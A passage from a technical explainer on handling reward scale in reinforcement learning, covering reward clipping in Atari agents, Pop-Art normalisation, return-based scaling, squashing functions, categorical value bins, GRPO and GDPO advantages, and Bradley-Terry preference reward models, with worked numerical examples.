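van Hasselt and colleagues explained the result partly by short-sightedness. Both agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so they took account only of rewards within the next dozen seconds or so. At 15 decisions a second, the usual rate for DQN, a reward 12 seconds away counts for 16 per cent of its value and one 30 seconds away for about 1 per cent. On this explanation, the unclipped agent found a good way to earn points soon, and paid for it later in ways that hardly affected its estimates. The clipped agent was just as short-sighted, but the habit of hitting as many things as possible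 happened to pay off in the long run. Time Pilot is therefore weak evidence that counting scores is a better goal than adding them up. An agent that could plan for the whole game would have no reason to prefer the lower total.

Other losses probably have a different cause. The unclipped agent scored less than random play in Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. A sensible strategy for earning large rewards should not do worse than random play, so something seems to have gone wrong in learning. In Video Pinball, a bonus multiplier raises the value of each bumper hit until the player loses a ball, and Dann and Thangarajah used the game as an example of progressive rewards. Their account would explain why clipping did so much better there, although the comparison was not designed to test it.

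### Is the benefit only a matter of scale?

Clipping seems to help by more than just keeping numbers small. Hessel and colleagues trained an A2C agent on the 57 Atari games, with eight runs per game, and changed only how it dealt with reward scale. The agent learned very badly from raw rewards, even though it used RMSprop and a limit on the size of its gradients. It did much better with Pop-Art, which rescales the numbers without discarding their relative size. Clipping did better still, with "a significant edge" over Pop-Art in the median human-normalised score.

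Their explanation was that counting rewards is a good heuristic in many Atari games, and that the behaviour it produces may make learning easier. They added that changing the distribution of rewards can affect how an agent explores and how much risk it takes. Their agent adjusted its own discount factor during training, so the fixed, short horizon blamed in Time Pilot is less likely to explain this result. In Centipede and several other games, however, the clipped agent got stuck with a poor strategy, and Pop-Art scored much higher.

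This is less favourable to Pop-Art than the near tie that van Hasselt and colleagues reported, though the two studies used different learning algorithms. When Schaul and colleagues trained agents with a single value function, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than three methods that kept the size of rewards, including Pop-Art and their own. Sullivan and colleagues called clipping "a simple and strong baseline that is hard to beat". They added stabilising techniques to PPO and recovered most, but not quite all, of the performance that it loses without clipping.

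An agent can learn from clipped rewards without always acting on them. The ten-head agent of Schaul and colleagues could follow either a clipped or an unclipped head in each episode, so it could pursue frequent rewards in games where that worked better and large ones elsewhere. They thought this choice explained a good part of the agent's improvement once its errors were properly rescaled. This makes the improvement less clear as evidence about scale alone, but it suggests using clipping as one of several candidate strategies and comparing them by true score.

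### Strikes, penalties and rare disasters

In Bowling, the number of rewards an agent collects is a poor guide to its score. Dann and Thangarajah noted that with clipped rewards, a strike earns no more than knocking down a single pin. The unclipped agent of van Hasselt and colleagues scored 102 and the clipped agent scored 68, both well below the human tester's 161.

Schaul and colleagues list Bowling and Skiing as games that clipping makes impossible to solve. In Skiing, the sign rule turns the large penalty at every step into -1, so the clipped return depends only on how long the run lasts, and an especially costly mistake counts no more than an ordinary step. Yet in the 57-game comparison, the clipped agent scored -9,022 on Skiing and the unclipped agent scored -13,585, while the human tester scored -4,337. An agent trained on clipped rewards can therefore outperform one that learns the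 right objective badly, even when clipping makes the best policy impossible to identify.

The same loss of information can hide a very large penalty. In Asterix, the agent loses a million points when the score counter resets, and Schaul and colleagues describe the ideal policy as stopping just before that point. After clipping, the reset gives a reward of −1, which the agent can make up by scoring once more. Clipping protects the network from a huge, disruptive error by hiding the size of the loss. This did no harm in the 57-game comparison, where neither agent scored above 20,000 in Asterix, but a much stronger agent would need to learn to avoid the reset.

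Rare penalties matter more outside games. Imagine a delivery robot that earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. On the fast route, it has a 1 per cent chance of breaking something and receiving -1,000 instead. The safe route takes twice as long, so the robot earns an average of 0.5 in the time one fast trip takes.

| Route | Average true reward | Average clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | -9.01 | 0.98 |
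| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true rewards clearly favour the safe route, but clipping makes an accident exactly as bad as a delivery is good, so the clipped rewards favour the fast route. An agent can still learn from clipped rewards to avoid frequent penalties, but it has no reason to take special care to avoid rare, severe ones.

### A robot rewarded for speed

Counting rewards is useful in most Atari games because the agent scores at some steps and not at others, so it can raise its clipped return by scoring more often. Continuous control, in which an agent sets quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints, lacks this feature. A control task may give a reward at every step and use its size to show how well the agent is doing.

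Suppose a robot's reward is its forward speed in centimetres per second. It receives 5 for crawling and 300 for running, but clipping turns both into 1. With γ = 0.99, the return is 100 for either, the highest a clipped agent can get. The robot can still learn to move forwards instead of standing still or going backwards, but the clipped rewards give it no reason to run rather than crawl, because it scores 1 at every step either way.

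Changing the unit only changes the speed above which clipping stops rewarding the robot for going faster. In metres per second, the crawl earns 0.05 and the run earns 3. Clipping between -1 and +1 leaves the crawl at 0.05 and reduces the run to 1, so the robot has a reason to speed up only until it reaches one metre per second. Taking the sign of the reward would give 1 for both in any unit.

The standard benchmarks largely avoid this situation by design. In the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated physical tasks, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so clipping doesn't change them. Hessel and colleagues trained an A2C agent with the usual Atari conventions, including clipping, on 28 of these tasks without further tuning. It did much worse on average than the agent with adaptive components. Clipping can't be the cause, because it changed none of the rewards. Possible causes are the fixed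 discount factor, the repetition of each action four times and the absence of any rescaling. The experiment is therefore not evidence for the speed example, which rests on arithmetic.

### Who still clips

Within a few years of the first DQN papers, researchers were looking for ways to avoid clipping. The 2018 study of non-expert demonstrations used raw rewards in A3C and compressed the value targets instead, on the grounds that clipping led agents to learn suboptimal policies. By 2021, according to Dann and Thangarajah, target compression had become the dominant way to learn from unclipped rewards in Atari. Several large-scale agents used it, including Agent57, which Dann and Thangarajah described as the state of the art.

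Clipping is nevertheless still in use. *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, from March 2026, trains its agents on rewards of -1, 0 and +1 and reports their results as raw scores, as DQN did in 2013. Its description of the experiments lists clipping among the ordinary settings and mentions one departure from the standard Atari protocol, the number of frames each action lasts. This example does not show that the highest-scoring Atari agents of 2025 and 2026 clip their rewards, and Agent57 had shown years earlier that a leading agent could do without clipping.

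## Can rewards be rescaled without losing their relative size?

Dividing every reward in a task by the same positive number keeps their relative size and leaves the best policy unchanged. The number is hard to choose because nobody knows before training how large the returns will become, and a divisor that suits the returns early in training is too small once the agent has improved. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the scale during training, or to change the form of the prediction so that scale matters less. Most of these methods change the value function's targets or errors rather than the rewards.

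### Pop-Art: normalising the targets

Pop-Art, the method that van Hasselt and colleagues tested against clipping, stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It keeps a running mean of the targets, μ, and a running mean of their squares, ν. When a target Y arrives, it updates both and computes the spread σ from them:

new μ = (1 - β)·μ + β·Y

new ν = (1 - β)·ν + β·Y²

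new σ = √(new ν - (new μ)²)

The constant β sets how quickly the estimates change. The network learns to predict the normalised target, (Y - μ)/σ. Pop-Art converts the network's output g back to the original units by computing σ·g + μ.

On its own, this would cause a new problem. A change in μ and σ alters the prediction for every state, including states that have nothing to do with the latest target. Pop-Art cancels the change by adjusting the last layer. If g = w·h + b, where h is a feature computed by the lower layers, the correction is

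new w = (old σ / new σ) · w

new b = (old σ · b + old μ - new μ) / new σ

Suppose that μ is 10, σ is 20 and β is 0.1, and that a target of 100 arrives. The old ν is 10² + 20² = 500. The new μ is 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 100 = 19, the new ν is 0.9 · 500 + 0.1 · 10,000 = 1,450, and the new σ is √(1,450 - 361) = 33. For a state with h = 1, the update looks like this:

| | Before | New μ and σ, no correction | New μ and σ, with correction |
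|---|---|---|---|
| Weight w | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.242 |
| Constant b | 0.1 | 0.1 | -0.212 |
| Network output g | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.030 |
| Prediction in original units | 20 | 35.5 | 20 |

Without the correction, the prediction for this state would jump from 20 to 35.5, although the agent has learned nothing new about it.

Gradient descent runs only after this adjustment, so the target of 100 becomes (100 - 19)/33, or about 2.5, whereas the old estimates would have made it 4.5. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that a normalised target can never be further from zero than √((1 - β)/β), however large the original target. That limit is 3 in the example and about 100 when β is 0.0001, so with the smaller β even the loss of a million points in Asterix would be normalised to a number no further than 100 from zero.

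Shifting and dividing the targets preserves their order and the relative distances between them. If one target was twice as far above the mean as another, it still is.

Pop-Art also removes the quadratic growth in updates to the lower layers. Van Hasselt and colleagues showed that, with plain gradient descent, it gives exactly the same predictions as training an unnormalised network and dividing the updates to its lower layers by σ². The top layer's updates are not divided, so that layer can still grow with the targets. Adam and RMSprop, by contrast, rescale the updates to every layer.

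The last-layer correction lets the estimates change quickly, so σ can grow before a huge target does any damage. In the binary-number experiment, which had a rare, huge target, the best β was about 0.3 with the correction and 0.0001 without it.

### One network for 57 games

A single mean and spread cannot suit several tasks at once, so *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (Hessel, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) gives each of 57 Atari games its own mean μ, spread σ and value output on top of one shared network. It adds these to IMPALA, an agent that collects experience from many copies of its environments in parallel and trains a policy and a value function together.

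The policy's update used the normalised numbers too. For game i, its size depended on

(G - μᵢ)/σᵢ - nᵢ

where G is the estimated return and nᵢ the normalised value prediction. A result that was unusually good by the standards of Bowling could then change the policy as much as one that was unusually good by the standards of Crazy Climber. The policy itself did not receive the name of the game, so it had to work out what to do from the screen. The agent needed the separate value outputs only during training.

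Hessel and colleagues report these median human-normalised scores over the 57 games:

| Rewards during training | IMPALA | IMPALA with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Unclipped | 0.3% | 107.0% |

(The paper's running text gives the last figure as 101 per cent.) A median of 0.3 per cent means that without clipping or normalisation, the agent learned almost nothing in at least half of the games.

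Pop-Art nearly doubled the median score even with clipped rewards, probably because clipping leaves differences in how often games give rewards. Once Pop-Art had adjusted for these differences, clipping barely changed the median. However, clipping did slightly better than Pop-Art in the later single-game tests of *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, so this result may not hold for other agents.

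A control agent with a separate value output for each game but no normalisation did slightly worse than plain IMPALA, so the extra value outputs do not explain the gain. Pop-Art also raised the mean score on DeepMind Lab, a set of 30 tasks in 3D environments, from 58.4 to 72.8 per cent (with each task's score capped at 100 per cent). It scored higher in all three repetitions of that experiment.

No table of multipliers fixed in advance could have had the same effect. The running mean passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber and never rose above 15 in Bowling. In Crazy Climber and Q*bert, the estimates also changed by several orders of magnitude during training.

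Normalising each task separately preserves the relative size of rewards within a task but, by design, not between tasks. That is sensible for Atari, where points in different games aren't comparable. But suppose a robot does two jobs and its reward for both is measured in pounds. Separate normalisation would give the two jobs similar influence over a shared network even if one paid a thousand times as much. If the network could not do both jobs well, its designer might prefer the better-paid job to have more influence.

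### Return-based scaling: dividing the errors

Schaul and colleagues left the targets in their original units and divided only the prediction errors. Their divisor σ comes from

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ)·E[G²]

where R is the reward, G the return, Var the variance and E the average. The discount factor γ has a variance because it drops to 0 at the last step of an episode, after which there are no more rewards. The formula approximates the variance of the errors early in training, and its derivation treats several related quantities as independent.

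The second term matters when rewards hardly vary. In an episode of 100 steps with a reward of 1 at each step and γ = 0.99, the variance of the rewards is 0, so dividing by their standard deviation is impossible. The agent still has to predict how long the episode will last. The variance of γ is about 0.0097 and the average squared return is about 1,713, which gives a σ of about 4.1.

Schaul and colleagues argue that dividing by the standard deviation of the returns would also be a poor rule. Two tasks can have the same set of returns, and so the same standard deviation, even if the returns change smoothly in one task and jump from step to step in the other. The errors will be larger in the second task, but this rule would scale both tasks by the same amount.

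Return-based scaling has no setting to tune, because it computes its averages over all the data the agent has seen. To handle a reward much larger than any before, it keeps the divisor at least as large as the value the same formula gives for the current batch. The new reward therefore affects the scale before it causes an update.

A positive divisor changes the size of the network's updates but not the target. The method therefore preserves the relative size of rewards completely, but a network whose output starts near 0 must still move all the way to 10,000 to predict that value. Pop-Art shortens that distance because the network only has to predict the normalised value.

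In the earlier experiment with ten value outputs, return-based scaling brought a large improvement. Pop-Art did almost as well by some measures, but its median score was far lower. In Asterix, Pop-Art's estimates jumped when the score counter reset, and the agent's performance collapsed repeatedly. Slower estimates, averaged over all past data, barely moved, and learning stayed stable. Fast estimates helped in the binary-number experiment, however, so neither speed is always best.

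### Large rewards that arrive late

Normalisation can make small rewards too small to learn from. Dann and Thangarajah showed this with Ponglantis, a game that starts as Pong and switches to Atlantis once the player scores 10 points. Rewards in Atlantis are about a thousand times as large. An agent with Pop-Art made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong stage. They think this probably happened because σ grew as soon as the agent reached Atlantis, and dividing by it nearly erased the learning signal from Pong. The agent then lost the skill it needed to get back to Atlantis.

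Dividing the rewards in every game by the same number keeps their relative size. If a point in Pong is a thousandth the size of a reward in Atlantis, any divisor that makes the Atlantis rewards manageable therefore makes the Pong point tiny.

Dann and Thangarajah's method, Spectral DQN, splits each reward into parts. This works like filling a row of buckets, from left to right, with capacities of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each part is the fraction of one bucket that is filled. A reward of 11 becomes (1, 1, 1, 0.5), since 1 + 2 + 4 + half of 8 is 11. For a negative reward, the parts are negative. Every part lies between -1 and +1, and 21 buckets are enough for rewards of up to about two million.

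The network predicts a separate discounted return for each bucket. Multiplying each prediction by its bucket's width and adding the results gives the full return, so the agent can still compare actions by their true value. The method helps because the designer can give each bucket similar influence on the training loss. When Dann and Thangarajah weighted the buckets by width instead, the agent did very badly on their two extreme games.

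With balanced weights, Spectral DQN got much further than the standard methods in both games. On six ordinary Atari games, it comfortably beat both comparison agents in three and lost to one of them in another. Spectral DQN shows that the agent's goal can preserve the relative size of rewards without that size determining how much the network learns from each one, although six games is a small sample.

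### Square roots and logarithms

A squashing function compresses large numbers more than small ones. Dann and Thangarajah describe one that Pohlen and colleagues introduced in 2018:

h(x) = sign(x)·(√(|x| + 1) - 1) + ε·x

where ε is a small positive constant. DreamerV3, a 2023 agent that learns a model of its environment, uses a logarithm, known as symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x)·ln(|x| + 1)

Both keep the order of the numbers but change the distances between them:

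| Original number | Square-root transform (with ε = 0) | Symlog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,600 | 39 | 7.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 999 | 13.8 |

Squashing the rewards rather than the values changes the task, much as clipping does. In the earlier choice between three 10-point pellets and a 200-point ghost, symlog makes the pellets worth 7.2 in total and the ghost 5.3, so the agent chooses the pellets, as it did with clipped rewards. The square root makes the pellets worth 6.9 and the ghost 13.2, so the agent correctly chooses the ghost. But with six pellets, their total rises to 13.9 and the agent wrongly chooses them.

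Squashing the values avoids this. The network stores a compressed value, and the agent reverses the compression before adding the next reward:

target = h(r + γ·h⁻¹(stored value of the next state))

Suppose the next state has a stored value of 9.05, which represents 100 in original units. With a reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, the value in original units is 10 + 0.99 × 100 = 109, which compresses to a target of about 9.5. The reward is added at full size before compression, so the target still represents 109 points.

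If outcomes are random, however, squashing values can change which action an agent prefers. A network trained with squared error learns the average of the squashed values, which is not the same as squashing the average. For example, an action that brings 0 or 200 points with equal probability is worth 100 on average. After the square-root transform, its average target is 6.6, which corresponds to only about 57 points. With symlog, the average target corresponds to about 13 points. In both cases, an agent that chose actions by these values would prefer a guaranteed 60 points to the gamble.

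Squashing also gives errors on small values more weight in learning. Predicting 20 when the correct value is 10 and predicting 1,010 when it is 1,000 are both errors of 10 points, so ordinary squared error counts them equally. After the square-root transform, the error on the small value counts about 65 times as much as the other, and after symlog about 4,000 times as much. This helps when an agent has to master an early stage that gives little reward, but hurts when it has to choose between two actions worth 1,000 and 1,010.

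Dann and Thangarajah report that Pohlen and colleagues found the square-root method did significantly better than Pop-Art on Atari. An agent using this method also eventually made some progress in the Atlantis stage of Ponglantis. Compression made the thousandfold jump in rewards much smaller.

A logarithm would compress the jump further, but Dann and Thangarajah explain that it lacks a theoretical guarantee. For the square root, Pohlen and colleagues proved that repeating the update brings the estimates closer to a fixed answer if γ is small enough. The proof requires a limit on how steep the function and its inverse can be, and the inverse of a logarithm has no such limit. In practice the difference may be slight, because the guarantee for the square root doesn't cover the settings people use either. With ε = 0.01, it requires γ to be less than about 0.02, and agents normally use 0.99 or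 more.

### Predicting a distribution over bins

Another way to avoid squared error is to turn the prediction into a choice among categories. The designer divides the range of possible values into bins, and the network gives a probability for each. The prediction is the average of the bin positions, weighted by these probabilities. A common target is the two-hot encoding, which splits the weight between the two nearest bins. With bins at 0, 10 and 20, a value of 13 becomes a weight of 0.7 on 10 and 0.3 on 20.

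The loss is the cross-entropy, the sum over bins of -t·ln(p), where t is the target weight and p the predicted probability. Its derivative with respect to the network's score for a bin, before the scores become probabilities, is p - t, which always lies between -1 and +1. Multiplying every value and every bin position by a thousand would change neither p nor t, so the updates would stay the same.

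The bin positions have to fit the task, so the range still has to be chosen with scale in mind. If 255 bins cover values from -15,000 to 15,000, neighbouring bins are about 118 points apart, which is very coarse for Pong. One solution is to combine bins with symlog, as DreamerV3 does. It places its 255 bins between -20 and 20 on the logarithmic scale, enough for values of up to about 485 million. Neighbouring bins then differ by about 17 per cent when values are large, and by less than 0.2 near zero.

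Nauman, Cygan and colleagues (2025), in *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical*, chose to rescale the rewards as well. They trained large value networks on many tasks at once, using 283 tasks from five benchmarks and the same hyperparameters throughout. For each task, they recorded the largest absolute return seen so far, Ḡ, and multiplied the task's rewards by

V / (Ḡ + λ)

where V is the highest value that the bins cover and λ leaves room for the entropy bonus. This is a change of unit for each task, so relative size within the task survives. A single extreme return could still do lasting harm, because Ḡ never falls. After a return of a million, ordinary returns of 1,000 would occupy a thousandth of the range.

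On nine humanoid locomotion tasks, Nauman and colleagues compared squared error, squared error with rescaled rewards, and cross-entropy over bins with rescaled rewards. Rescaling only partly reduced the differences between tasks in error and gradient size. Replacing squared error with cross-entropy reduced them further and improved multi-task training scores. The comparison supports using bins in addition to rescaling, but it doesn't show whether bins alone would have been enough, because they didn't test bins with unscaled rewards.

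The full system outperformed strong agents that specialised in a single task, but the loss function was only partly responsible. Nauman and colleagues tested every combination of three changes: a larger network, a cross-entropy loss, and a learned description of each task as an extra input. The larger network accounted for about 60 per cent of the improvement. The cross-entropy change also included the rescaling, so it is harder to tell how much cross-entropy contributed on its own.

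Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) relied on bins without normalising rewards in *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples*. Their agent, EZ-M, predicts both rewards and values as distributions over bins. It learns a model of its environment and searches through possible actions before it moves. It controls a simulated humanoid robot in up to 14 tasks. Liu and colleagues report that it solved, or got the best result on, 7 of 9 tasks of medium difficulty and 10 of 14 harder ones. EZ-M had 16 million parameters, while the agent by Nauman and colleagues that they compared it with had a billion.

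This shows that an agent can do well on these tasks with bins and unscaled rewards. It is weaker evidence that the bins were the reason, because Liu and colleagues' main tests did not replace them with ordinary regression. They did test the agent without several of its other components, and found that separate stores of experience for each task mattered most. The agent also still uses some normalisation, since it rescales its estimates to between 0 and 1 when it compares actions during the search.

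### What happened when PPO borrowed these methods

DreamerV3 performed well on a wide range of tasks with one set of hyperparameters, and many of its techniques for handling scale seemed likely to work in other agents. Sullivan and colleagues added them to PPO, one at a time and all together. They tested each version on 57 Atari games and on 35 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where returns already lie between 0 and 1,000.

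Besides symlog and two-hot bins, Sullivan and colleagues tried percentile scaling, which they applied to PPO's advantages. An advantage is an estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected, and PPO's policy update depends on it. Many versions of PPO divide returns by a running standard deviation. When rewards are rare, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies noise. Percentile scaling instead divides by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of recent returns, and only if the gap is greater than 1.

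None of the techniques gave a general improvement. Symlog helped PPO a lot on Atari without clipping, but made it worse with clipped rewards or on the Control Suite. Percentile scaling helped slightly without clipping and hurt slightly with it. Manual and automatic tuning of the hyperparameters did not change these results. These methods seem worth using when returns vary widely, and seem to slightly hurt performance when they don't.

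Two-hot bins lowered performance in nearly every test, even when combined with symlog. On the Control Suite, removing them from the full set of techniques improved the results. Sullivan and colleagues suspected that a poorly chosen range was the cause, since they had to use one range for each collection of tasks. But in Breakout, reducing the range to 1 lowered performance only slightly, so the range may not fully explain the results.

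This is hard to reconcile with the results of Nauman and colleagues because the two studies differ in almost everything else. Nauman and colleagues trained much larger networks with a different algorithm and rescaled each task's rewards to fit the bins. *Stop Regressing* also found advantages for categories over squared error. On balance, bins look useful for large value networks that learn from their own changing predictions, but there is little reason to expect them to help any given agent.

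### Several rewards for one language model

Language-model training now often uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does not need a value function. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO adds up the rewards for each response. It then subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

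Each prompt therefore gets its own scale, much as each game did in multi-task Pop-Art. If a group has only two responses and their totals differ, the advantages are always -0.71 and +0.71, so they preserve only the order of the totals. With three or more responses, the advantages also preserve the relative distances between totals.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from Nvidia, pointed out what this does when a response earns several rewards at once. Suppose that there are two rewards, each either 0 or 1. GRPO gives the same advantages to a pair of responses with totals of 0 and 1 as to a pair with totals of 0 and 2, even though the better response in the second pair met both goals. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately and adds the results:

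| Totals of the two responses | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -1.41 and +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | -0.71 and +0.71 | -0.71 and +0.71 |

GDPO then normalises the sums once more over the whole batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

Summing first also lets the reward with the largest spread dominate. In one of their tasks, where a model learns to call external tools, correctness earns between -3 and 3 and the right format earns 0 or 1. Take a group with one response of each kind (the GDPO column leaves out the final step over the batch):

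| Response | Correctness | Format | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, right format | 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| Correct, wrong format | 3 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Incorrect, right format | -3 | 1 | -0.71 | 0 |
| Incorrect, wrong format | -3 | 0 | -1.00 | -1.73 |

Format hardly matters with GRPO, but with GDPO it matters as much as correctness, so a correct answer in the wrong format is worth no more than a wrong answer in the right format. This is because GDPO normalises the two rewards separately, which removes their relative size. If the designer deliberately gave correctness a wider range, GDPO needs explicit weights to restore the difference. In this group, a weight of 6 on correctness would restore GRPO's proportions.

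In five training runs of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the tool-calling task, GDPO reached higher rewards than GRPO for both correctness and format. In mathematical training with a limit on response length, the correctness reward began to fall after about 400 steps under GRPO but kept rising under GDPO. Liu and colleagues report that the largest gains over GRPO in accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, were 6.3 per cent for one small model and 2.3 per cent for another.

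GRPO was also tested without the division by the standard deviation, which other researchers had already dropped because it distorts the balance between easy and hard questions. With eight responses and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a question that only one response gets right has 44 per cent as much total advantage, ignoring signs, as a question that half of them get right. Dividing by the standard deviation raises this to 66 per cent. Without the division, reward totals of 0 and 2 also produce larger advantages than reward totals of 0 and 1. On the tool-calling task, this version matched the gains in correctness but failed to learn the format.

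A model may favor one goal over another even when their rewards have equal scales. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward was much easier to get than another, the model often concentrated on the easy one, and even large weights did not always prevent this. Giving the easy reward only when the harder one had reached a set threshold worked better. This changes the task itself, because a short but incorrect answer, for example, would no longer receive any reward for being short.

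## How does predicting comparisons avoid the scale problem?

A comparison label records only which of two clips is better, so it is the same whether the better clip scored 1 point higher or 1,000. This means nobody has to choose a range of rewards. A network that predicts a distribution over bins never receives huge corrections, but someone still has to choose the range of the bins.

### From two clips to a probability

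The reward model that Christiano and colleagues trained takes one moment of behaviour and outputs a predicted reward, r̂. In the Atari games, the input was a stack of four frames. The score S of a clip is the sum of the predictions for its steps:

S = r̂₁ + r̂₂ + … + r̂ₖ

The sum has no discount, so a reward counts the same wherever it falls in the clip. Atari clips had 25 steps, and robotics clips had 15 to 60, depending on the task.

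The next step turns the scores of two clips, A and B, into a probability that the judge prefers A. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives every item a positive strength and assumes that an item's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times out of four. Lambert derives the usual form by writing each strength as e^S, which allows the scores to be any number, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A then leaves only the difference between the scores:

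d = S(A) - S(B)

P = e^S(A) / (e^S(A) + e^S(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))

This is the logistic function of d. It turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 2 into 88 per cent and a difference of -2 into 12 per cent. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

The label μ is 1 if the judge preferred A, 0 if the judge preferred B, and 0.5 if the judge found them equally good. Christiano and colleagues discarded pairs that the judge could not compare. Training then minimises the cross-entropy:

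loss = -μ·ln(P) - (1 - μ)·ln(1 - P)

If the model gives A an 88 per cent chance of being preferred, the loss is 0.13 when the judge prefers A and 2.13 when the judge prefers B.

Although each label compares whole clips, the model learns a reward for each step. The same network scores every step of every clip, so it can lower the loss by giving higher rewards to events that are more common in the preferred clips. Reward models for language use the same loss, but they usually give a whole response one score instead of adding up scores for its parts.

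### The size of each correction

The derivative of P with respect to d is P·(1 - P). The derivative of the loss with respect to d is therefore

-μ·(1 - P) + (1 - μ)·P = P - μ

Since P and μ both lie between 0 and 1, this derivative is never larger than 1 in size. It has the same form as the derivative for bins, a predicted probability minus a target. When the judge prefers A, it takes these values:

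| Score difference d | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss | Derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| -10 | 0.005% | 10.0 | -1.00 |
| -2 | 12% | 2.13 | -0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | -0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | -0.12 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | -0.00005 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast decision-making models, describes the shrinking derivative as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the model has not yet learned. By the formula, the corrections are larger when the model has the order wrong than when the two scores are similar, which is where the survey says they are largest.

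Now take a new model that gives every clip a score of 0. With squared error, the derivative for each clip is the prediction minus the true total. With comparisons, there is one derivative for the pair:

| True totals of A and B | Derivatives with squared error | Derivative with a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | -3 and -1 | -0.5 |
| 3,000 and 1,000 | -3,000 and -1,000 | -0.5 |
| 1,000,000 and 1 | -1,000,000 and -1 | -0.5 |

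A rare, enormous reward can't overwhelm the other examples the way 65,535 did in the binary-number experiment. If the Asterix counter resets during a clip and the agent's score drops by a million points, the clip loses its comparison, and that label can't change the model more than any other lost comparison could.

The limit of 1 applies to the gradient with respect to the difference between the scores. The gradient for a single weight is P - μ multiplied by how much more the score of A responds to that weight than the score of B does, and this second factor has no fixed limit. In regression, however, large targets force the weights to grow, which makes the outputs more sensitive to further changes. Comparison labels don't force this growth just because the true rewards are large.

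### A change of unit leaves the labels alone

An error-free judge always picks the clip with the higher true total reward. Christiano and colleagues used such a judge in many of their experiments, a program that could read the true reward. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 doesn't change which clip has the higher total or whether two clips tie, so the program's judgments stay the same.

The reward model's training data are therefore identical at both scales. With the same random seed, the reward model would learn the same weights, and since the agent learns only from that model, the training run would be the same. In Luo's experiment with Catch, multiplying the rewards by 1,000 reduced A2C from near-perfect to random play. The multiplier would have made no difference if A2C had learned from a reward model trained on error-free comparisons.

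Predicting comparisons also avoids the scale problem when the size of rewards changes within a task. If the agent discovers a new source of points and its clips start to earn ten times as much, the label for each new comparison is still 0, 1 or 0.5.

A person who watches two clips never sees the unit of the reward, so a change of unit can't affect that person's labels either. It can affect the labels of some imperfect judges, though. Suppose a program adds random errors of around 5 points to each total before comparing them. It will often misjudge 12 against 10 but almost never 12,000 against 10,000, so its labels change with the unit unless its errors grow by the same factor.

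A constant added to every predicted reward also cancels if both clips have the same number of steps. Adding 0.3 to every predicted reward raises the score of a 25-step clip by 7.5, so the difference between two 25-step clips stays the same. If one clip had 50 steps, its score would rise by 15 and the constant would not cancel.

In language-model training, the two responses being compared usually answer the same prompt. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt would leave such comparisons unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine a zero point for the learned reward, which causes other problems.

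### What sets the scale of the learned scores

Predicting comparisons removes the unit of the true reward, but the learned scores still have a scale. Multiplying all of them by 3 would turn a difference of 1 into 3, and raise the predicted probability that the higher-scored option is preferred from 73 per cent to 95 per cent. The scale that best fits the labels therefore depends on how consistent the judges are.

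If many judges compare the same two responses and 88 per cent prefer A, the loss is lowest when P is 0.88, which requires a score difference of 2. If 62 per cent prefer A, the loss is lowest at a difference of 0.5.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain where this randomness could come from. In their account, each response has a fixed true value V, but each judge adds a personal bias to it and then picks the response that seems better. The Bradley-Terry model follows if the difference between the two biases has a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. If s is the spread of that distribution, the probability that a judge prefers A is

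P = 1 / (1 + e^(-(V(A) - V(B)) / s))

Only the gap divided by s appears in the formula, so we can't estimate the gap and the spread s separately from the labels. The usual solution is to set s to 1, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists among the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. The learned score difference is then the true gap divided by the true spread. A gap of 10 becomes a score difference of 2 if the true spread is 5, but only 0.5 if it is 20. Labels from careful judges therefore produce larger score differences than labels from careless ones, even for the same responses.

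If a judge makes no errors, the spread is 0 and the scores have no natural limit. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who wins all five games against another. The data are most likely if the winner's chance of winning is exactly 1, which requires an infinite gap between the players' scores.

The same thing can happen to a whole reward model. If it already ranks every pair in its training data correctly, multiplying all its scores by 2 doubles every difference and so lowers the loss on every pair. For a pair with a difference of 2, the loss falls from 0.13 to 0.018, and another doubling lowers it to 0.0003. Since doubling the scores always lowers the loss further, no finite scores minimize it.

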